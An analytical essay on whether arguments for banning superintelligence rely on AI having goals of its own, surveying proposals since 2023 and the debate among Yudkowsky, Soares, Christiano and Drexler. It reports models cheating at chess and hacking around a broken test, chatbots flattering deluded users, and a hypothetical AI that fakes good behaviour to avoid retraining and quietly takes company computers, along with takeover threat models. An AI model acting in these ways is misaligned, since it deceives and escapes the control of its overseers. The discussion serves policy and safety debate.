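# Does the Case for Banning Superintelligence Depend on AI Having Goals?

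## What has been proposed since 2023, and what it means for an AI to want something

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built such a system, but many leading AI companies have said they intend to. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have asked governments to ban any development that could lead to superintelligence. Most of their proposals would keep the ban in force until certain conditions are met.

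The best-known argument for a ban concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, or humanity at large, intend. Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody can set a goal by editing those numbers by hand. Training might therefore produce a misaligned superintelligence, one with aims that nobody intended. If it were also better than people at everything they might do to stop it, they could lose control of it permanently. Critics reply that AI wants nothing and that this argument treats software as if it had desires. How much this objection weakens the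 case for a ban depends on which ban is at issue and what "wants" means.

### The calls for a halt

The first call to draw wide attention was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories (31,810 by the institute's count) wanted laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and said they did not want to stop AI development in general. They gave their reasons as a series of questions about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss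 of control of civilisation, none of which mentioned what goals an AI would have.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay in TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down big clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He argued that a superhumanly smart AI built under anything like present conditions would most likely not care about people and would kill everyone. He considered exempting systems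 trained only on problems in biology, never on text from the internet, and never to the point where they start "talking or planning". He would have dropped the exemption at the first sign of complication, but it suggests that even he saw some kinds of AI as much less dangerous than others.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published its widely quoted *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The statement is a single sentence to the effect that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, so it is a mistake to count it among the calls for a halt, as people sometimes do. The lack of a policy helps explain how the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it while their companies kept building AI. The Center later described the statement's purpose as establishing a consensus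 about the risks.

In November 2023, Miotti published a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would have states prohibit the development, possession and use, civilian or military, of any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation, and a legal limit on their number is called a compute threshold.) States would regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP and ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright, regardless of how much computation they used. They would meet at least once a year to revise the cap, which Miotti expected to fall as better algorithms reduced the computation needed to build dangerous systems. An international agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it knew how to build and deploy such systems safely. Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture,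 wanted to end the race between companies and between countries, and his preamble gave equal weight to the dangers of AI escaping control and of people misusing it.

Two years later the Future of Life Institute made a broader demand in a much shorter text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, together with strong public buy-in. The preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction. On launch day, 22 October 2025, Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of the field. The institute later counted 134,015 signatories.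 Some commentators, including the policy writer Dean Ball, objected that the text did not indicate how a moratorium would work.

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published the next month covers that at length. They are members of MIRI's technical governance team, and they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They, too, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some existing models already exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which they estimate used about four times as much. Their main reason, like Yudkowsky's, is that misaligned AI systems could take over.

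In 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed bills to ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the British Parliament on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister to back it and to seek an international agreement, but the government declined to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), its ban would be permanent, unlike those proposed earlier, but its pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

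Those who want to ban superintelligence define it by what it can do. The 2025 Statement defines it as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and Miotti's treaty defines it as exceeding human performance in most or all domains. The Sanders bill also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A machine could meet any of these definitions without having aims of its own. Goals come up in the argument for a ban. Sanders told Cappelletti that a system smarter than people "could act independently of human control", which is close to what many people mean when they say that AI will want things. But saying that an AI wants something can mean at least four things, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

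### Four meanings of "want"

The main argument for a ban does not depend on AI feeling desire. The objection that computers feel nothing may well be right, but it does not rebut that argument. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, presumably felt no desire to win. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the danger does not depend on whether AIs are conscious, since he thinks it comes with any powerful system that searches hard for outputs meeting complicated criteria. (He worries separately that developers might create conscious machines without noticing, and would then owe them rights.) He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take the same position in *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI may or may not turn out to have humanlike feelings, and that by "wants" they mean only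 that it behaves as though it wants things.

Their own claim is about behavioural wanting. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares (2023) says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He illustrates this with an example he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably begin to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

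Wanting of this kind comes in degrees. In *The Road to Wanting*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a rock, which just falls. A thermostat can hold a house between 70 and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever. A beaver, they speculate, can notice that one sort of twig keeps breaking and look for another sort. The ability to predict where an action will lead, and to choose between actions by their predicted results, increases from the rock to the beaver.

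Deep Blue had that ability in chess. Whatever Kasparov played, it searched the tree of possible moves and steered the game towards positions that were good for it. A commenter in the discussion under Soares's post denied that a chess program wants to win, because it does nothing to stop someone from turning the board over, swapping some pieces or refusing to make its moves. The commenter argued that if a chess program does count as wanting to win, then knowing that a system wants something tells us nothing about how it will behave in the real world. If it doesn't count, then a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

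The dilemma seems to arise from not specifying which obstacles an AI can overcome. A chess program can respond to nearly any move by its opponent but can't stop someone from physically interfering with the board, so it wants to win only within a very narrow range of situations. Saying that an AI wants something therefore tells us little unless we also specify the obstacles it would keep working around. For a ban, the relevant obstacles include people trying to switch the system off.

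A language model that plays chess can have a wider range of actions than a chess computer like Deep Blue. In a test that Fortune (2025) described, Palisade Research told several models to win a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Some of the models cheated, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which got help from Stockfish itself and apparently treated the rules as one more obstacle to winning. Deep Blue could not have done that because it could only make chess moves.

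But the aim of winning came from Palisade's instructions. If the researchers had then told the same model to fix a bug in a payroll program, it would presumably have dropped chess and worked on the bug. Winning was an assigned goal, one that a user or developer gives a system for a single task. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this point against Soares in the same discussion. If an AI wants something only in the sense that it proposes good strategies that adapt to obstacles when a person asks for it, the person can change what the AI wants by typing a different request. Christiano wrote that arguments about AI risk depend "pretty crucially" on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants. He thought Soares had established that AIs want things in the harmless sense, then drawn conclusions that require wants people can't control or test.

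One reply to Christiano was that he should have considered the whole system, not just the model. A program can repeatedly prompt a model with no aims of its own for the next step towards some end. The combination may then pursue that end as persistently as any agent, even though nobody trained the model to have goals about the world. This seems right, and it means that assigned goals can do serious harm. The person who assigns the goal may choose a bad one, or the system may reach a harmless goal by means that the person would never have picked, as in the games against Stockfish. But Christiano is still partly right, because people who notice the harm can easily stop it as long as the system still follows new instructions.

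An imaginary chess-playing AI shows what it would mean to have coherent goals of its own, or aims that stay stable across situations and fit together well enough to organise its behaviour over time. It tries to win chess games when asked to, and it keeps trying when asked to do something else. Told to fix a payroll bug, it fixes the bug and quietly reserves some of the company's computers for chess. When its developers plan to retrain it, it behaves as they would like in their tests so that they leave its interest in chess alone. Another commenter in the discussion described the contrast with o1-preview as one between "being able to pursue goals" and "having a goal". People can pursue almost any objective for a while without devoting their lives to it, and an AI assistant could do what its users ask without any larger plan.

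People are only partly coherent themselves. One participant compared many human desires to a pie-making business, which forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without any effort to keep it going. Another answered that people run pie businesses for money, status or their families, and that they do keep and protect those aims. Both descriptions can fit the same person and presumably the same AI, in which case the useful question is how much of the AI's behaviour its stable aims explain.

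That question needs care, because any behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score, and for any sequence of behaviour, someone can afterwards write one that the behaviour maximises. Another commenter observed that a description that fits every behaviour is no use for predicting what a system will do. So to claim that a system has coherent goals, we should be able to use the goals that explained its past behaviour to predict what it does in new situations. The chess-guarding system would pass this test. An engineer could give it a task unrelated to chess and watch where the spare computing power went.

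A critic who says that AI wants nothing could be denying any of these four things. Denying felt desire does not affect the argument about takeover. Denying behavioural wanting altogether is hard to reconcile with software agents that already work through long tasks and recover from setbacks. The serious challenge to the argument is to deny that AI has coherent goals, since nobody has yet explained why a system without them would resist a change of instructions.

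### What it is for a ban to depend on the claim

A policy depends on a claim if giving up that claim alone would change what people are justified in doing. People's reasons for supporting the policy are a separate matter. Scher and colleagues describe their proposed halt as "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", but add that others may support it without sharing those concerns, because it would also help against misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states. Giving up the claim about goals would therefore remove some supporters' main reason for a halt without affecting the reasons of others.

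A little arithmetic makes the idea of dependence more exact. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence would have coherent goals of its own, *a* the chance of catastrophe if it did, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if it did not. The overall risk is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If we invent values of 50% for *p*, 18% for *a* and 2% for *b*, the risk is 10%. Scher and colleagues say that many experts accept roughly this chance of extinction, and call it unacceptable. If someone proved that no superintelligence would have goals of its own, *p* would fall to zero and the risk to 2%. Whether a ban would still be worthwhile depends partly on its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they expect it to forgo benefits, burden industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. It also depends on the kind of catastrophe that remains possible. They think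 that humanity could probably survive the harms that AI does as a tool, but could not recover from a takeover. If so, the remaining 2% risk is less than one fifth as worrying as the original 10%.

A supporter of a ban need not be confident that AI will have goals. In the same sum, if *p* is only 20%, *a* is 50% and *b* is zero, the risk is again 10%. Evidence that advanced AI will probably lack coherent goals would therefore weaken the case less than critics might hope, unless it lowered *p* substantially or showed that the goals would be easy to correct.

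If the claim failed completely, the danger might vanish, because systems like the chess-guarding one might never exist. Other dangers would remain but might not justify a ban on their own. A terrorist who uses AI to design a weapon is dangerous whatever the AI wants, but a government could decide that policing and strict limits on who may use the strongest systems were enough.

A ban might also remain justified in one country but no longer be justified worldwide. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control anywhere could overpower people everywhere. This reasoning applies less obviously to unemployment, which a state can do something about within its own borders.

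A ban might also be right eventually but premature now. Yudkowsky's urgency in TIME comes largely from his beliefs that a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing and that nobody would survive to learn from the first mistake. If powerful systems did not resist correction, many early failures would be more like air crashes, which are terrible for those involved but which others can learn from. Governments could then reasonably wait for clearer evidence before adopting a ban. But in September 2026, Miotti urged them in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

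## The case for a ban because superintelligence would pursue its own goals

Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest version of this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument has five steps:

1. Long, hard tasks reward systems that stay on target when things go wrong.
2. Companies that train AI to do such tasks will therefore produce systems that want things in the behavioural sense.
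3. Training does not determine which things those systems end up wanting.
4. Almost anything they might want is easier to get with more resources and no interference from people.
5. People would lose the resulting contest with a superintelligence.

The steps use "want" in different senses, and someone could accept the first two in full without seeing any reason for a ban.

### Why long tasks reward persistence

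In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what an AI would need to cure various diseases. Alzheimer's might have a simple drug treatment that an AI with good intuitions about medicines could find. They think cancer is more likely to need an AI that understands human biology far better than today's scientists do, though they aren't sure. Curing ageing, they think, would take an AI that works out what it needs to know, designs experiments to find out, and keeps going when they fail. They accept that some very useful AI might not be driven at all, but they expect companies to build driven AI anyway because companies want to solve the harder problems too.

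Persistence is useful because nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong. *The Road to Wanting* retells a story from the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre about a wasp that drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, then checks inside before bringing it in. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight inside. A fixed routine works until something disturbs it, but an animal that learns from failed attempts can cope with new disturbances. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a little of this ability helps, so natural selection could build it up gradually, and they expect AI training to do the same.

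Yudkowsky and Soares think AI has already begun to show driven behaviour. OpenAI tested its o1 model on capture-the-flag exercises, which require the model to break into a computer and find hidden text. In one exercise, a fault in the test had kept the target from starting. The model looked for another way in and started a new copy of the target that printed the text. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that driven behaviour "comes automatically".

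This is good evidence of behavioural wanting. But o1 was pursuing a goal that the testers had assigned, as were the models that cheated at chess. The first two steps require only an assigned goal, so they could be true of a machine that works persistently on whatever people ask it to do and stops when they tell it to.

### Why training might produce the wrong goals

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce another is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but few people spend their lives trying to have as many as possible. They want hot meals, good tools, popular friends and attractive partners, all of which helped their ancestors to reproduce. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they could satisfy these desires while having fewer children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from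 AI. An AI with a drive that only overlaps with what developers reward will do well in training, and the difference may show only when the AI is clever enough to find options that training never offered.

In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host, Spencer Greenberg, objected to Soares that developers seemed to have much better control of GPT-5 than of GPT-3. Soares replied that this is predicted equally well by the theory that AI is coming to care about what its developers intend and the theory that it cares about odd things that happen to coincide with their intentions during training. To tell the theories apart, he looks at cases where the coincidence breaks down, such as chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions. If someone asks these chatbots what to say to a person with symptoms of psychosis, they recommend telling the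 person to get some sleep, but when they talk to such a person themselves, they may say that he or she is the chosen one.

Soares is right that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do. But it seems too strong to say that the improvement is no evidence at all. The two theories predict the same behaviour only in situations like those in training, and the public constantly puts models into situations that their developers did not anticipate. If newer models behave better in those situations too, that should be at least slight evidence for the more hopeful theory.

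The delusion cases also give the argument too little support. A chatbot that flatters people because users rewarded flattery has a bad habit, and Soares himself describes "shallow, superficial drives" towards things that were associated with success in training. Bad habits can do serious harm without the AI pursuing any goal. The argument requires the AI to have coherent goals of its own, which is a much stronger claim than that o1 works hard at puzzles.

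The comparison with evolution has limits too. Natural selection could act on human desires only through their effect on reproduction, while developers can target particular behaviors and train a model to change them. Soares doubts that this gives them much control. He points out that when OpenAI told an overly flattering model to stop flattering people, the instruction largely failed. He also notes that when Elon Musk's company tried to make its Grok model less "woke", Grok began to call itself Hitler. Both cases suggest that developers correct their models clumsily, though neither model resisted correction.

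### Why almost any goal would lead to conflict

Suppose that a superintelligence acquired coherent goals that nobody intended. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, we could predict some of its behavior without knowing those goals, because the same means serve very different ends. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) gives an early version of this argument. Machines would not share our evolutionary history, so there is no reason to expect them to have a human lust for power, but nearly all goals are easier to meet with more resources. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to have flattering conversations could both use more computers and electricity. Both would also do better if nobody switched them off or changed their goals.

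People usually pair this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a system will not become kind just by becoming more intelligent. MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The problem* (2025), goes further and argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, because most of the states of the world it might try to bring about do not include human life. On this view, not knowing what a superintelligence would do does not make a good outcome as likely as a bad one.

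That seems to be a fallacy, but counting the possible goals doesn't tell us how likely each one is. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people like, which presumably makes some goals far more likely than others. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that getting close to the intended goals is not enough. On the podcast, Soares gave the example of the taste for sugar and fat, which helped our ancestors eat well but now leads people to eat Oreos and Doritos.

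A more serious gap is that an AI could have goals without having a reason to keep acquiring resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that the arguments for expecting AI to be goal-directed may not all be about the same property. If an AI always does whatever maximises some score over the state of the world, it will often have a reason to control anything that affects the score, which could be nearly everything. But the goal-directedness that companies pay for may be nothing like this. An assistant that has to book a flight by Friday can keep trying after a website breaks or a card is declined, but it would gain nothing from owning a power station. Instrumental convergence becomes dangerous when a goal is open-ended and long-lasting, so that more resources keep helping.

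This step therefore depends on the system having coherent and particularly ambitious goals, and it seems to be the least secure part of the argument. Some theorists think theorems about consistent choice justify this step by showing that capable systems tend towards maximisation anyway.

The last step, that people would lose, requires no further assumption about what the system wants, except that it would continue the conflict. The 2014 agenda compares a superintelligence with humanity, whose intelligence has let it invent tools and strategies for controlling its surroundings. Critics often ask exactly how an AI would win, but one can be confident that Stockfish will beat an amateur at chess without predicting its moves. The comparison is less convincing if AI improves slowly. One reader of *The problem* objected that its conclusions rely on very fast progress to superintelligence. With slower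 progress, people would first encounter the same faults in systems too weak to defeat them, and would have some chance to learn from those faults.

People who find each of the five steps only a little more likely than not still have reason to take the case for a ban seriously. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If all five steps have to hold, and each is equally likely given the ones before it, each needs a probability of about 98% to produce a 90% chance (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about the breadth of an AI's goals. But a 10% chance, which Scher and colleagues already consider unacceptable, requires only about 63% per step (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10).

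### Whether planning requires wanting

The argument begins with the link between ability and wanting, the subject of Soares's 2023 post. He was answering people who thought language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven agents would change their minds. AI at the time was poor at long tasks, such as original engineering projects, and showed few signs of wanting anything. Soares claimed these were more or less the same fact. To reach a distant target in a world full of surprises, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way round it and turn back towards the target. If obstacles kept diverting it to other targets, it would rarely reach the original one.

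He added that the target need not be the one the developers intended, though he admitted that he gave even less argument for this. A system built to get past obstacles might therefore treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle.

A later reviewer of the post restated its main point in commercial terms. AI does not try hard to achieve long-term goals by itself, which is good news to someone worried about a takeover. But investors who hope that AI will found and run companies see this as a defect, and engineers are working to fix it. The reviewer agreed with the point but denied that it proves we are doomed.

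Christiano thought Soares had overstated the link. A system can work out which action would produce the most X without wanting X, just as a locksmith can explain how a burglar would get into a house without wanting to burgle it.

Another participant replied that this was beside the point. Soares accepted that a system can plan for X without wanting X, but claimed that it could not plan well without wanting anything. The locksmith answers because of some other aim, such as pleasing a customer. A very capable question-answering AI would probably also have aims, though answering questions need not be one of them. This reply describes Soares's view fairly, but it does not establish whether those other aims would be dangerous.

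In answer to the idea of a planner without wants, Soares first argues that the world is too large for a system to write out a complete plan in advance, because the right action depends on what happens along the way. Another participant quoted this answer against Christiano. For a research programme of twenty experiments, each with ten importantly different possible results, a complete plan would have to cover 10²⁰ possible sequences of results and include an interpretation of each. A scientist who thinks again after every experiment has to interpret only the twenty results that actually occur.

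Soares applied this to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If people asked it for a plan to do something very difficult, it might be useless because it found no plan or ran out of time and memory. It might recommend building another system that reasons as events unfold, and then people would have to make that system safe. Or it might ask for constant updates and give one instruction at a time, and few people could understand the instructions. Soares argued that an oracle used this way does the work of an agent, and that calling it an oracle only makes people less worried than they should be. He accepted that not every valuable task is like this, and thought that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

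Christiano's supporters saw no difficulty in asking the same question again after each event. One of them described an AI that works towards a six-month objective while a person reviews its work an hour at a time and scores each hour by how well it seems to serve the objective. The AI might care only about its score for the hour, and the six-month objective would belong to the reviewer, who could change it. Soares's argument shows that something has to keep track of the target as circumstances change, but a person could do this instead of the AI, as could a program that people can read and rewrite.

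Hourly review is slow, though, and people would struggle to judge work they did not understand. A company that lets its AI work unsupervised for months may get ahead of one that checks, so companies would face commercial pressure to give the AI the long-term objective itself. They might not give in if, as the engineer Eric Drexler argues, they could get the benefits of superintelligence without building a unified agent. Even an oracle asked to design a fusion power plant would have to anticipate what might go wrong and revise the design, and one participant feared that it would be thinking much as an agent does even though it never acted.

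Christiano thought that AI could become harmful. He expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but he attributed this to training rather than to long tasks themselves. A system that earns high reward in many situations may well come to want reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. He also thought that every new language model provides evidence. AI was getting better at longer and longer tasks without showing the wants that matter for a takeover, and he believed this should already have made Soares somewhat less confident. He asked which tasks AI would be unable to do until it wanted things, and Soares does not answer this in his post. AI has become far better at long tasks since 2023, so it should now be easier to check whether it has also developed aims that nobody assigned.

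The reviewer listed three ways a system could be good at long tasks and still be safe, none of which Soares discusses in his post. The system's goals might include being honest and helpful, and these might take priority over finishing the task when they conflict. Whatever makes it persistent might not also lead it to deceive or resist people. Or developers might avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, for example by keeping a person involved in each decision.

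### From AI's goals to a ban

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a ban is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence because of how they rank the risks.

Most of the large risks that Scher and colleagues describe would come from AI as an increasingly capable tool. Rapid automation could destabilise economies. New military capabilities could undermine deterrence and tempt states to strike first. Criminals or terrorists could use AI for large cyberattacks or to develop new biological weapons, and governments could use it for surveillance, propaganda and repression, leaving a few people with extreme power. Scher and colleagues say that any of these risks might justify slowing or stopping AI for decades and might bring unprecedented catastrophes, but they think humanity could probably survive them.

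Scher and colleagues see a greater and less reversible danger: AI might stop being a passive tool and become able to disempower humanity permanently. Extinction could plausibly follow in two ways. The AIs might kill people deliberately, for instance to prevent them from building rival AIs, or people might die as a side effect of the AIs pursuing goals that made no provision for human survival. Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable protection because nobody, including a regulator or an international standards body, knows how to align a superintelligence.

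Takeover is therefore their main reason for a halt, and their appeal to people with other worries is weaker than it may look. They call a halt the only acceptable answer to a takeover, but say only that it would be effective against the other dangers. Someone who cares only about unemployment might accept that a halt would help and still prefer a less drastic policy.

The estimates they cite do not separate these dangers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction once AI can outperform people at every task. The question, as they report it, did not specify a cause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could describe a war or an engineered pandemic as well as a takeover. So we can't tell from these figures how much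 of the risk would remain for someone who rejected the claim about goals.

Some of their evidence that alignment is hard has little to do with goals either. They mention that users can easily jailbreak today's leading models by writing requests that get around the developers' restrictions. This shows that developers lack control, but a model that anyone can persuade to ignore its instructions is almost the opposite of one that stubbornly pursues its own aims. Their other examples, models that lie to users or exploit unintended ways of scoring well, come closer to supporting the argument.

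*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) relies much more heavily on the contrast between tools and agents. Miotti wrote it in June, two months after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The American government had responded with voluntary reviews of new models and then with export controls. Miotti thinks such measures miss the larger danger because they treat AI as a weapon. He argues that international security assumes people control the most dangerous weapons and decide when to use them. People control even nuclear weapons in this way, but superintelligent systems would be "agents able to pursue their own objectives", and no human would control what they did.

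Miotti calls this the ultimate principal–agent problem. Economists use the term for situations in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ and whose actions are hard to monitor. A company's owners, for example, cannot watch everything its manager does, and the manager may care more about a large salary than about the company. If the manager had no interests of their own, most of the problem would disappear, leaving only honest mistakes. The comparison therefore holds only if AI systems, besides being autonomous, have objectives that differ from ours and persist when nobody is watching.

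He offers less support for that than for the rest of his case. He says that companies are making AI as autonomous as possible, and that developers grow these systems from data without understanding them. (Amodei has put the share they understand at perhaps 3%.) This is reason to doubt that anyone could rule out harmful goals, but it does not show that such goals exist.

The contrast also matters to Miotti's claim that a treaty is feasible, since he believes that no country would benefit from building superintelligence or from anyone else building it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first country to build it gains 1 if it keeps control and loses 10 if it doesn't. Building it is worthwhile on average only if the chance of losing control is below about 9%. If superintelligence were an obedient tool, that chance would be close to zero and every great power would have a strong reason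 to build it first, so a treaty would have to restrain countries that expected to gain by cheating. If the chance were 50%, a country that cheated would be acting against its own interests.

Countries would still need a treaty in that case, because they might disagree about the odds, and a country that expects its rivals to go ahead faces the danger whether or not it stops. Scher and colleagues say that Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. MIRI's *Summary* of their agreement describes the same difficulty for states, which have nothing to gain from a machine that goes rogue but do not want to give up the benefits of AI or fall behind. The claim about goals makes cheating less attractive only to governments that believe it.

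Other parts of Miotti's case would apply to any sufficiently dangerous AI, whether or not it had goals. He argues that governments could enforce a ban because large data centres are visible from satellites and advanced chips come almost entirely from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. He urges them to act quickly because, within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips may make superintelligence so easy to build in secret that governments could no longer monitor a ban.

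These authors object to machines whose goals nobody knows how to choose. None of them argues that humanity should never build superintelligence because it would have goals. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity should build it someday, once it understands the subject much better. If researchers learned to choose an AI's goals reliably, the argument for a ban would no longer hold, even though the AI would still have goals.

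### Consciousness, malice and a single objective

The argument does not depend on AI being conscious, as Yudkowsky wrote in TIME. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, he and Soares guess that a superintelligence would not have subjective experience. They think consciousness may be part of how people plan and understand themselves but not the only way to do either, just as a human arm needs blood but a robot arm does not. They also do not expect AI to have humanlike emotions. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, they warn against projecting human traits onto a machine that imitates people, and against assuming that a machine must be as rigid as the ones we are used to.

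The argument does not require an AI to be malicious. When Greenberg suggested on Clearer Thinking that an AI without good intentions might kill us, Soares replied that indifference would be enough, because people tend to die as a side effect when very capable machines use the world's resources for their own purposes. Even the deliberate killing that Scher and colleagues describe would be a precaution against rival AIs and would not require hatred.

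Finally, an AI could pursue its own goals without having one explicit objective. Soares expects a "tangled web of correlates", meaning many drives that were each associated with success in training, much as people want sweet food and admiration rather than having one overriding wish for descendants. This makes the argument more realistic, since nobody writes a single objective into a modern AI model, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict. With many drives, it is more likely that at least one will involve some concern for people, and that concern might prevail when it conflicts with the others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Resources for Chapter 5* that AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Humans are mixed evidence on this, since they also have many drives and have wiped out many species but spent heavily to save others.

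## The case against a ban, with and without the claim that AI wants nothing

Some critics think AI will never acquire goals of its own, and if they are right, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fails. Others oppose a ban without denying that AI might have dangerous goals, because they expect people to keep control of it or think enforcing a ban would do more harm than good. Still others worry a great deal about misaligned goals but would rather slow AI development than stop it.

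### Drexler on what training selects for

Eric Drexler, the engineer who doubts that anyone needs a unified superintelligent agent, gave the fullest version of the claim that AI wants nothing in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. Every intelligent creature people have known evolved, so they tend to expect any intelligent thing to look after itself, pursue its own ends and resist control. Drexler calls this expectation the creature frame and thinks it misleads people about AI.

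Evolution selects whole organisms, and every living thing descends through an unbroken chain of copied DNA going back billions of years. An animal's abilities exist because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, or came along with something that did. AI developers instead adjust a model's weights to reduce its errors on training tasks, and they keep the architectures, methods and data that produce useful models. None of this rewards a model for lasting longer. The training algorithm also uses a bad intermediate version's errors to work out the next adjustment, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on.

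Drexler argues that this kind of selection produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role and otherwise does nothing. He doesn't expect that to change when systems start to accumulate knowledge over long periods. Copies of a deployed system can pool what they learn, for example, so that each copy improves even though no single copy lasts or needs to. He also denies that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, makes it want to do more of what it was trained to do. A system trained to win a game has not learned to want to play.

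If Drexler is right, the argument from instrumental convergence is much weaker. He accepts the thesis as the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals. A system that merely reasons about a goal when asked has no use for extra resources.

Drexler allows that AI can pick up human-like drives by imitation. Language models learn from text by and about people who fear death and seek power, and may reproduce these patterns when the context triggers them. A footnote lists other ways for AI to acquire goals, including reinforcement learning, designs that keep a goal active over time, and companies' pursuit of profit. Drexler calls the result "contingent agency". He thinks better training, design and governance can deal with it, whereas a drive that the whole system depended on would be much harder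 to remove.

Drexler's original title claimed more than this argument supports, and he says so fairly directly in the revision. He adds a list of things he does not claim, including that AI systems cannot behave in goal-directed ways ("they can and do"). He still maintains that current methods do not produce animal-like survival drives by default.

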